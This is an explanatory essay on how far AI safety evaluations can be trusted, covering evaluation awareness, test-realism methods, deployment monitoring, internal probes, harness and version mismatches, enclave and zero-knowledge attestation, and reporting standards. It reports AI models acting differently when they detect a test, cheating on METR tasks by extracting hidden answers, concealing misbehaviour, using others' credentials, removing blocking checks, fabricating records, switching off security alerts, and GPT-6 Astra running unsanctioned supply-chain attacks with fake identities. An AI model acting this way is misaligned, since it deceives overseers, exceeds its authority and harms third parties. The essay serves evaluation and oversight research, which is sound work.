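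In its recent system cards, Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested in models' internal activity as well as their written reasoning. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit using tools that read this activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. As cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

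cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. The objection is a serious one for anybody relying on the audit. If awareness affected choices in 43 per cent of transcripts, the audit's other results could be too favourable, too harsh or about right.

### Which way the results lean

The simplest way to measure the effect is to change what the model is told and keep the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in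 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice chose the wording change that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. A blunt announcement also differs from the subtle cues in a normal test. Still, the comparison isolates a cause, which a count of mentions can't do. A tester who ran only the labelled version would have underestimated the shortcut rate by a factor of five.

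OpenAI found the opposite error in a study published in November 2026. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

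The models' beliefs about what the test measured mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs in which they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent of runs in which they assumed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. This may be because a model on guard against planted text has a reason to ignore a warning. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they tested only six models and could match tests to real cases only roughly.

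A relying party therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every system is somewhat worse than its tests suggest. Finding the direction of the error requires a comparison with real use, or an experiment like peralice's on the same system and kind of task.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

A model's behaviour during a test can also spoil a measurement of its capabilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

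METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

When METR scored cheating as failure, its usual practice, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

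The figures measure different things. The lowest, 11.3 hours, reflects what the model achieved within the rules. It could be far too low as a measure of capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. A claim that a model lacks some dangerous capability needs an upper limit on what the model can do, which the test could not provide. METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

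METR was somewhat reassured by the model's visible faults, which included concealing misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported them and would probably detect worse ones too. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults. Training might have removed the faults or taught the model to avoid detection, and either would produce cleaner test results. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine which happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

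### More realistic tests

The most direct remedy is to make testing resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one way to do this. OpenAI's researchers take real conversations from a recent deployment, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They then check those replies for unwanted behaviour.

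In Srivastava's terms, this raises ε towards δ. If half of real conversations contain the trigger, five replayed conversations have a 97 per cent chance of including it, whereas the original test needed 300,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance. The pharmacy's silent trial has the same advantage, as long as the assistant can't tell from its instructions that no customer will read its answers.

Replaying conversations doesn't help find behaviour that is also rare in real use. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, it still takes about 300,000 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. OpenAI accepts this limit and says the method represents only risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic. Targeted tests can look for behaviours that hardly ever occur. A new model may also attract new uses, which old conversations won't contain.

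Realistic tests are hardest to build for agents, which use tools and see the results. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's findings, if a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers, the model may notice that the situation is artificial even though the conversation was real. Replayed text can also keep the style of the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and found that the original model still influenced how test-like the transcripts appeared. OpenAI expects the work of making tests realistic to continue indefinitely, since an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

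### Monitoring in use

Once a system is in service, its operator can observe real use instead of imitating it. If half of customers' questions triggered a harmful answer, a pharmacist who checked ten random answers a day would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding one on the first day. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, the pharmacist would need about 300 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. By then, an assistant that answered 1,000 questions a day would have given about 300 harmful answers. Monitoring can therefore quickly detect the large gaps between testing and use that Srivastava's passive bound describes, but it takes much longer to detect rare harms.

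Monitoring a system in deployment can support a claim made before release only to the extent that the developer's staff have already used the system for real work. OpenAI monitors such internal use. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents monitoring in training and deployment as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. For the audits, OpenAI gives other AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for faults. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

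A monitored agent may also interfere with the monitoring. In one internal case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this included the monitoring system's notifications, so it switched off security alerts. Nothing suggests it meant to hide anything. A developer who cites monitoring as evidence should show that the monitored system can't turn the monitoring off, and that staff would notice if the alerts stopped.

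### Inspecting the model's internals

Testers might be able to distinguish two models by their internal workings when their behaviour is the same. Li and colleagues cite work in which simple classifiers, known as probes, detected evaluation awareness in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Other researchers weakened or strengthened the internal patterns associated with this awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. Testers can suppress these patterns and observe how a model acts, which gives an estimate of the effect that cheema found missing from Anthropic's card.

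Srivastava calculates how much a probe could contribute. Its sensitivity α₁ is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its specificity α₀ is the share of other inputs it correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect probe. According to the paper, a tester can estimate the average harm in use to within e, with a chance of error of at most η, by collecting

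18 / (γ²e²) × ln(12/η)

samples from real use and as many again from evaluation. The trigger rate ε doesn't appear, so a rare trigger in testing would no longer matter. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula gives about 62,000 samples of each kind.

This result depends on several conditions. The tester must have access to the model's internals and a probe that does better than chance. The trigger must be either on or off. The tester must also know the probe's sensitivity and specificity, which requires examples with known answers, much like a positive control. The inputs must come from real use, because any difference between simulated and real inputs adds to the error.

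The last condition removes much of the probe's benefit. A tester who has random inputs from real use and can score the model's outputs on them can estimate the harm rate without a probe, using only about 740 inputs for the same margin of error and confidence. The probe helps mainly when the scorer can't recognise the harm, or when the model might behave well because it has detected that it is being tested.

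The derivation also seems to contain a mistake. Suppose a tenth of uses trigger the behaviour, the behaviour is always harmful when triggered, and the probe is right 90 per cent of the time. The true harm rate is then 10 per cent, but the paper's correction for the probe's errors gives about 1.2 per cent, however many samples the tester collects. The claimed sample size shouldn't go into an attestation until someone repairs the proof.

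The paper's correction for how often the trigger occurs is sound and useful. If a probe flags a share q of inputs, the true share is (q − (1 − α₀)) / γ. Anthropic reported 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. If the whole procedure, including the judge, had a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, the true share of transcripts would be about 41 per cent. If the sensitivity were the same but the specificity were 70 per cent, it would be about 22 per cent. Without knowing the sensitivity and specificity, a reader can't tell how common the behaviour was.

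Even an accurate probe detects only what its designers trained it to find. Santos-Grueiro notes that researchers don't yet know whether particular internal features correspond to safe behaviour in general or to something narrower, such as habits specific to the test. For example, a probe for evaluation awareness could show that a model didn't detect the test, but it wouldn't reveal a failure caused by a child's weight being given in pounds.

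Outside groups have started to examine whether OpenAI's own evidence would reveal hidden behaviour. In November 2026 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (pursuing a high score by unintended means). Apollo Research will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims are that no subversion was found, so their strength as evidence depends on the fourth.

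## Whether the tested system is the one in use

The tester ran the 520 prompts on a Monday. Before the pharmacy's assistant opened to customers, the model's supplier released an update, and an engineer shortened the assistant's instructions to make its replies faster. The clean result applies to the assistant as it was on Monday, and whether it also applies to the one on the website depends on which parts have changed and how much each change matters.

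### The parts of a deployed system

A language model consists of weights (the numbers that training produces) and a program that runs them. Customers never use the weights alone. The chain's assistant also has a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), filters, tools, other software around the model, and rules about who may use it.

| Part | In the pharmacy's assistant | A change that could void the test |
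|---|---|---|
| Weights | The commercial model | The supplier replaces the model, or compresses it to save money |
| System prompt | Instructions to refer questions about children to a pharmacist | An engineer deletes that line |
| Filters | A program that blocks replies with doses above a set limit | The chain switches it off after complaints about blocked replies |
| Tools and data | A medicines database that the model searches | An update puts doses per kilogram where total doses used to be |
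| Surrounding software | Code that decides how much of a conversation the model sees | Long conversations lose their first messages, including the patient's age |
| Access rules | Registered customers only, 20 messages a day | The chain removes the limit |

These changes void the result because nobody has tested the new combination, though they don't necessarily make the assistant less safe. A change to the access rules is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't alter each reply. If a harmful request succeeds once in a hundred attempts, an attacker with 20 messages a day has an 18 per cent chance of success each day. With 500 messages a day, the chance is over 99 per cent.

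### Two scores for one model

The surrounding software, often called a harness, can matter as much as the weights. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

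The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher one came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The two runs also used different reasoning-effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the second. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness.

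OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record instead raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because ChatGPT and Codex do. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but anyone relying on those products needs results from the settings the products use. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, since a common interface is fairer for comparing companies.

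Many reports soon dropped the harness labels. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, they compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, achieved in a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra still scored far higher than Sol in the Standard harness, at 62.7 per cent, but a reader of these reports would have credited the new weights with an improvement that came partly from the software around them.

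For safety, the choice of harness matters most when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a capability. Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort in the Standard harness. An evaluator could have taken this as evidence that the model copes badly with unfamiliar environments, and a customer with a better harness would have disproved it without changing the weights. Such a claim should name the best harness the evaluator tried, and it needs reassessing when a better one becomes available.

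### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Evaluators sometimes remove a part of the system on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would attack targets outside the scope of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so no attack reached a real computer. AISI also had the model's cyber classifiers switched off. These are filters designed to block such activity, and AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt without them.

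According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

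Estimating how often the public product carries out such attacks from the 29.2 per cent figure would require measuring how many of them the classifiers stop. If they stopped 95 per cent, about 1.5 per cent of runs would still end in a completed attack, assuming that a blocked model doesn't try another route. The scenarios were also cybersecurity exercises, which make up a small part of ordinary use. In AISI's view, the test's main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation.

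Other parts of the set-up affected the result. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A deployment in which a person answered "no" would be a different system from the one tested. According to Help Net Security, AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target on the simulated internet. Vague instructions therefore don't fully explain the behaviour.

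OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The conflicting results can all be correct, because the tasks, instructions and definitions of a violation differ, but together they don't support the unqualified claim that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol.

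In December AISI published a test of whether models could break through a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the safeguards were off and that the results don't reflect performance where they are on, as in public deployment. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had planned, though no login credentials. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The runs are strong evidence of what the two Astra models can do once inside such a network, but they don't show whether either could get in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from inside and from outside separately.

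### The Llama 4 variant on LMArena

A developer can also test one model and release another under nearly the same name. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The score ranked second on the site, but it came from what Meta described in the announcement as an experimental chat version, which the public could not download.

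LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model had been customised to optimise for human preference. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that readers could judge the replies. It also revised its policies and added the public version of Maverick to its leaderboard, where it first ranked about 32nd. Meta denied training its models on test sets and said that it experiments with many customised variants.

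Meta had disclosed that the experimental version on LMArena differed from the model people could download, but in a phrase that readers easily missed. LMArena measures how much people like a model's replies, not whether they are safe. But a safety test of the experimental version would have been just as poor a guide to the model that people downloaded.

### When a result expires

Matching the retest to the part that changed is more practical than retesting everything after every change, which would be safe but so expensive that a developer might put off useful repairs. New weights call for the whole programme, including the red teaming, because nobody can predict which answers they will affect. A new system prompt or filter calls for all the automated tests and a short search for new weaknesses. After correcting one entry in the medicines database, the chain could rerun the questions about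 that drug. If the chain raises the message limit, it can keep the old replies but has to recalculate the success rate for attackers who can retry.

Small changes add up, however. Suppose the supplier updates the model every two weeks, and each update has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a fault the chain would not accept. The chance that no update has introduced such a fault is 90 per cent after five updates, but only 59 per cent after a year. To keep that chance above 90 per cent, the chain should retest every ten weeks, even if each update looks harmless. An end date on the attestation also helps guard against changes outside the system, such as a new jailbreak or a new kind of question from customers.

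The chain could therefore write that its result applies to a numbered version of the model with the system prompt, filters and database of 2 March. The statement would lapse on 11 May, or earlier if any of those parts changed without a retest. The chain would also withdraw it early if anyone reproduced a dangerous answer, or if a check of the scorer showed that it had missed some. The end date protects even people who never check the statement's status. Withdrawal works only if the people who rely on the statement hear about it, so the chain should keep a public page with its current status.

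### Checking an online model from outside

All of this assumes the chain knows when the model changes, but it reaches the model over the internet and never sees the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that suppliers have a reason to substitute a cheaper model for the advertised one, and that most customers would struggle to notice.

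To look for a substitution, a customer can save many replies to the same prompts on the day of the test. Later, the customer sends the prompts again with the same settings and checks whether the two sets of replies could plausibly come from the same model. Comparing single replies is little use because a model varies its wording. If the tested model adds a warning to its answer to a question 70 per cent of the time, and its replacement does so 50 per cent of the time, the customer needs about 93 replies from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The customer needs fewer replies per prompt when combining many prompts and comparing whole replies.

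Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten replies per prompt, it detected a typical alteration, such as compression of the weights, about 77 per cent of the time. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and found that the replies from 11 had a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

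A detected difference shows that the old result may no longer apply, but not that the new model is less safe. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the replacement might differ only on subjects the prompts don't cover, and a supplier who recognised the prompts could use the original model to answer them.

### Signed test records

Cryptography can identify a system more exactly. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing one number in the model's weights changes the hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed particular bytes and that nobody has altered them since. Together, hashes and signatures can tie a test result to exact versions of the model and the test.

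Software developers already use a format called in-toto for signed statements about how they built and tested a program. An in-toto statement identifies its subject, normally by a hash, and lists claims about it. *Signed evidence*, documentation from the software vendor Akka, describes a red-team record in this format. The record can contain the experiment, the dataset version, the build and the name of the model under test, the attack styles, the version of each scoring rule and a hash of the final report. Any change to the record after signing would invalidate the signature.

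The pharmacy could publish a record like this with little effort, and an auditor could use it to find out which scoring rule produced the clean result. But the record would identify the model by name rather than by a hash of its weights, so the weights could change while the record stayed valid. In Akka's system, the record is also signed with the same key the customer uses to sign its own software releases. The signature therefore shows that the tested company vouches for the record, but the company could also sign a record of a test run it had invented.

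### Audits inside protected hardware

Having a computer chip sign the result is one way to avoid relying on the tested company's word. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) does this with trusted execution environments, or enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer. The processor encrypts an enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what happens inside. The chip hashes the software loaded at the start and signs the hashes with a key that nobody can extract. Computer scientists call this remote attestation. It is narrower than attestation in conformity assessment, since nobody reviews the evidence or decides whether it is enough.

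Before the audit, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data. The enclave starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key and issues a signed statement that the key belongs to an enclave running that image. The developer checks the statement and sends the encrypted model weights, and the auditor does the same with the tests. Neither sees the other's files, which protects the developer's trade secrets and keeps the developer from training on the test questions.

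The enclave then decrypts both, calculates their hashes and runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps the test code from interfering with the rest. The output is a single score. A signed statement ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and goes into a public log. (The paper's pseudocode passes only the hashes to the signing function. An implementation has to include the score as well, or someone could change it without invalidating the signature.)

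When a customer uses the model, a new enclave fetches the audit record from the log. The supplier loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the record. The customer's software checks the chip's signature and the log before sending an encrypted question. The reply comes with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and the model's audit score. If the answer recommended a dangerous dose, the customer could show a regulator which audited model had produced it.

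For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and 12 cents on a graphics processor. They report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, but these prices imply about 48 times, and 21.7 matches the ratio for the processor without an enclave. If the pharmacy's 520 replies averaged 300 tokens, the audit would cost about $9 and take almost 24 hours, against 19 cents and 13 minutes on a graphics processor. That is affordable for a test of this size. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that work with graphics processors to cut the overhead to about five times, though in 2025 these could not yet spread a large model over several processors.

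The researchers had to compress the model because memory was limited. Their scheme allows a developer to audit a compressed copy while customers use the original. The enclave can certify that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The copy gave toxic replies to 2.4 per cent of 500 prompts and the original to 2.6 per cent. The similar rates are reassuring but imprecise, because the 95 per cent interval for the copy alone runs from about 1.2 to 4.2 per cent. On a general knowledge test, the copy answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly and the original 58.9 per cent, so compression changed some of the model's behaviour.

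Users of the scheme also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken several kinds of enclave. A supplier can repeat the audit on hardware from different manufacturers, which makes the result harder to forge but gives thieves more places to steal the weights from. The signature covers only what runs inside the enclave. If the pharmacy kept its filters and medicines database on an ordinary server, it could change either without affecting the model's certificate.

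### Zero-knowledge proofs

A year earlier, South and colleagues had proposed a method that relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone performed a calculation correctly. Anyone can check the proof quickly without repeating the calculation or seeing its secret inputs, which in this case are the model's weights.

The developer converts the model into a circuit, a list of every operation in a single run. A setup program uses the circuit to generate a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The developer then runs the test set in the normal way and generates a proof for each pair of input and output. Each proof shows that a model whose weights have a certain hash gives that output for that input. Anyone with the proofs can confirm that they are valid, that they all contain the same hash and that the outputs produce the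 published score.

The developer can hide the individual outputs and prove only the score, but this makes the evidence less useful because outsiders can't check the outputs for faults the developer never mentioned. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that has good overall accuracy but is much less accurate for some groups of people.

After release, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the supplier to prove that the tested weights produced it. The proof comes after the answer, so it doesn't slow the service. Each proof covers only one answer, but challenging randomly chosen answers can support a wider claim. If a supplier secretly used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of answers, 59 random challenges would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it, as long as the supplier couldn't predict which answers it would have to prove.

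This takes too much computation to be practical for large models. The slowest model in the experiments was a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte key, although checking it took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, so with replies of 300 tokens, the pharmacy's 520 prompts would take one machine almost 14 years. Many machines could share the work, but the 8-billion-parameter model that Schnabl and colleagues audited is 32,000 times larger, and proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations.

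South and colleagues acknowledged that their system could not yet handle the leading models. Two years later, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) still called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, but reported no new measurements.

### What a signature leaves open

Bicakci's own proposal uses enclaves to check how a public agency scores grant applications with a language model. The record includes hashes of the weights, the software, the prompt template and the scoring criteria, and an auditor compares them with a list of approved hashes that the agency published beforehand. The pharmacy would need a similar list for its system prompt and filters. An agency that maintains its own list could approve whatever it is running, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to maintain the list.

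According to Bicakci, the record proves that the approved model processed the unaltered application under the approved criteria and that nobody changed the output afterwards. It doesn't prove that the score was fair or the criteria sensible. The same holds for safety tests. An enclave would sign a perfect result on 520 harmless prompts, and the signature would be as valid as one on a demanding test. South and colleagues concede that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the auditor keeps the test data secret, customers see only a hash of it and can't judge its relevance for themselves.

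A valid signature also doesn't show how many times the developer ran the evaluation. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, running the 520 prompts three times instead of once raises the chance of at least one clean run from 59.4 to 93 per cent. The developer can then publish only the clean run, with a genuine record. In the scheme of Schnabl and colleagues, each enclave publishes its result automatically, but the machine's owner could cut the connection before a bad score gets out. Their threat model excludes attacks that only block communication. However, the enclave publishes its encryption key before the run starts. If those keys went into the public log with the hash of the model, readers could count the runs that never produced a score.

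## Standards for writing down an evaluation

A signature shows that nobody has altered a record since someone signed it, but the record may still lack facts a reader needs. Researchers have proposed several formats for what it should include. The formats have confusingly similar names and differ mainly in their intended readers. A reader who doubts the tester needs different facts from one who wants to rerun the test, or one who wants to know how much evidence a clean result provides.

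### What each format covers

Staufer and colleagues wrote Audit Cards for readers who doubt the auditors. They scored 25 earlier papers on what each recommended reporting, grouped 24 recurring items into a template, and refined it through interviews with ten experts from companies, non-profits and government. The card covers who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. The access entry covers whether the auditors could see inside the model, whether its safeguards were on, and how much time and computing power they had. The integrity entry covers how the auditors were chosen, who paid them, and what they had agreed not to disclose. All this can go in a system card instead of a separate document.

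*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) presents a card of about a page for hurried readers, which the researchers designed after reviewing 68 papers on evaluation reporting. The card lists the kinds of input and output tested, the languages tested, and one line for each capability or safety test, giving the benchmark, the metric, the score and how the evaluator prompted the model. Another section covers any risk assessments by outsiders. The researchers also want developers to link to the card wherever people obtain the model, and to name a team that answers challenges to the card's claims. They call the format preliminary and have not yet tested it on readers.

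STREAM is a specialist standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) develops it from an earlier checklist. Three lead authors wrote separate drafts, merged them, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts. Five people used a near-final version to score two published reports, which exposed criteria that readers interpreted differently. Version 1 has 28 criteria, covering the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, the model's scores, a baseline for comparison, and the interpretation. A developer gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper earns nothing.

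The criteria for interpreting results are the most demanding. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical developer that commits in advance to a threshold of 60 per cent, the score of a science undergraduate, on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score would be only weak evidence that it has that skill, and the developer would need to run more tests.

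Small details of method can change what a score means. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model can identify what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 per cent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, on which o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but a reader who didn't know it was the easier one would have concluded that the newer model was no more capable.

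Kaur's template is meant to help readers judge how much a clean result shows. A laboratory fills in its 22 fields once for each combination of model and harm category. The fields include the exact numbers of trials and failures, the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, the success rates of the same procedure against unsafe and acceptable systems, and the strongest claim the design supports. If a harm is too rare for any feasible benchmark to measure, Kaur wants the laboratory to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

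Kaur describes the work as mostly reporting, with little new measurement. That is fair for the counts, but a red team's success rate also requires a positive control. The reporting template calculates the effective sample size from m, which it defines as the number of replies per prompt, but the correction for reworded prompts depends on how many prompts share a template. An evaluator who collected one reply to each of ten wordings would enter m = 1 and get no correction.

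Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead assembled records from what others had already published. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Their software combines three kinds of data: descriptions of benchmarks, which a language model compiles from papers and code repositories; results from a shared database of test runs; and details of the models. It also reconciles variant names, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark and the metric behind it.

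Each card shows whether the settings needed to rerun the test are missing, how much of the documentation exists, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. A technical reader sees the missing settings by name, while a policymaker reads in plain language that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. Ghosh and colleagues chose not to grade developers, so the cards only show what is missing.

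The closest thing to official guidance is AI 800-2, NIST's draft on automated benchmark tests, released for comment. Its practices are voluntary, and evaluators who cite them should name the version, because the draft may change in response to comments. The draft already has some influence abroad. NIST (2026) says that a preliminary consensus among the international network of AI institutes reflects it, and NAAIMES (2026), the network's own best-practice document, refers evaluators to AI 800-2 for the extra problems that AI agents raise.

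There is much less evidence that evaluators fill in the other formats. Ghosh and colleagues judge that most reporting formats remain proposals, and observe that documentation people must complete by hand has seldom caught on. Their own cards are live, but the project's software fills them in, and integration with platforms such as Hugging Face is still under way. The clearest commitment by an evaluator comes from SecureBio, two of whose staff helped write STREAM. SecureBio says that in every model assessment it follows principles expanding on a different standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. It has also published some of its pre-release findings separately from the developer.

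### What published reports leave out

Four reviews have measured, using different criteria, how much developers and evaluators disclose. In all four, scores were much easier to find than the conditions that produced them.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each part of the Audit Card, where 2 means thorough reporting. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only three reports included any information about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and it mostly concerned the people who supplied human baselines, not the auditors. None included criteria for when its findings would become obsolete. Even among four documents from one developer, Google DeepMind, scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

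Rules and policies did little to close these gaps. Of 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, eight required or recommended disclosing facts about an evaluation's integrity, and two did the same for access and resources.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the model reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives to each other, so the comparison used 23. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of these and fully met eight. For its best-documented test, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied, the o3 report 11 of 20 and the Gemini report five of 19.

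None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. All three lacked a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion. The reports came out before STREAM did, so their scores are a baseline and don't show whether developers would comply with a standard they had seen. All the assessors had helped write STREAM. To limit the effect of their own judgement, they scored most tests independently in pairs and sent their conclusions to the companies for comment.

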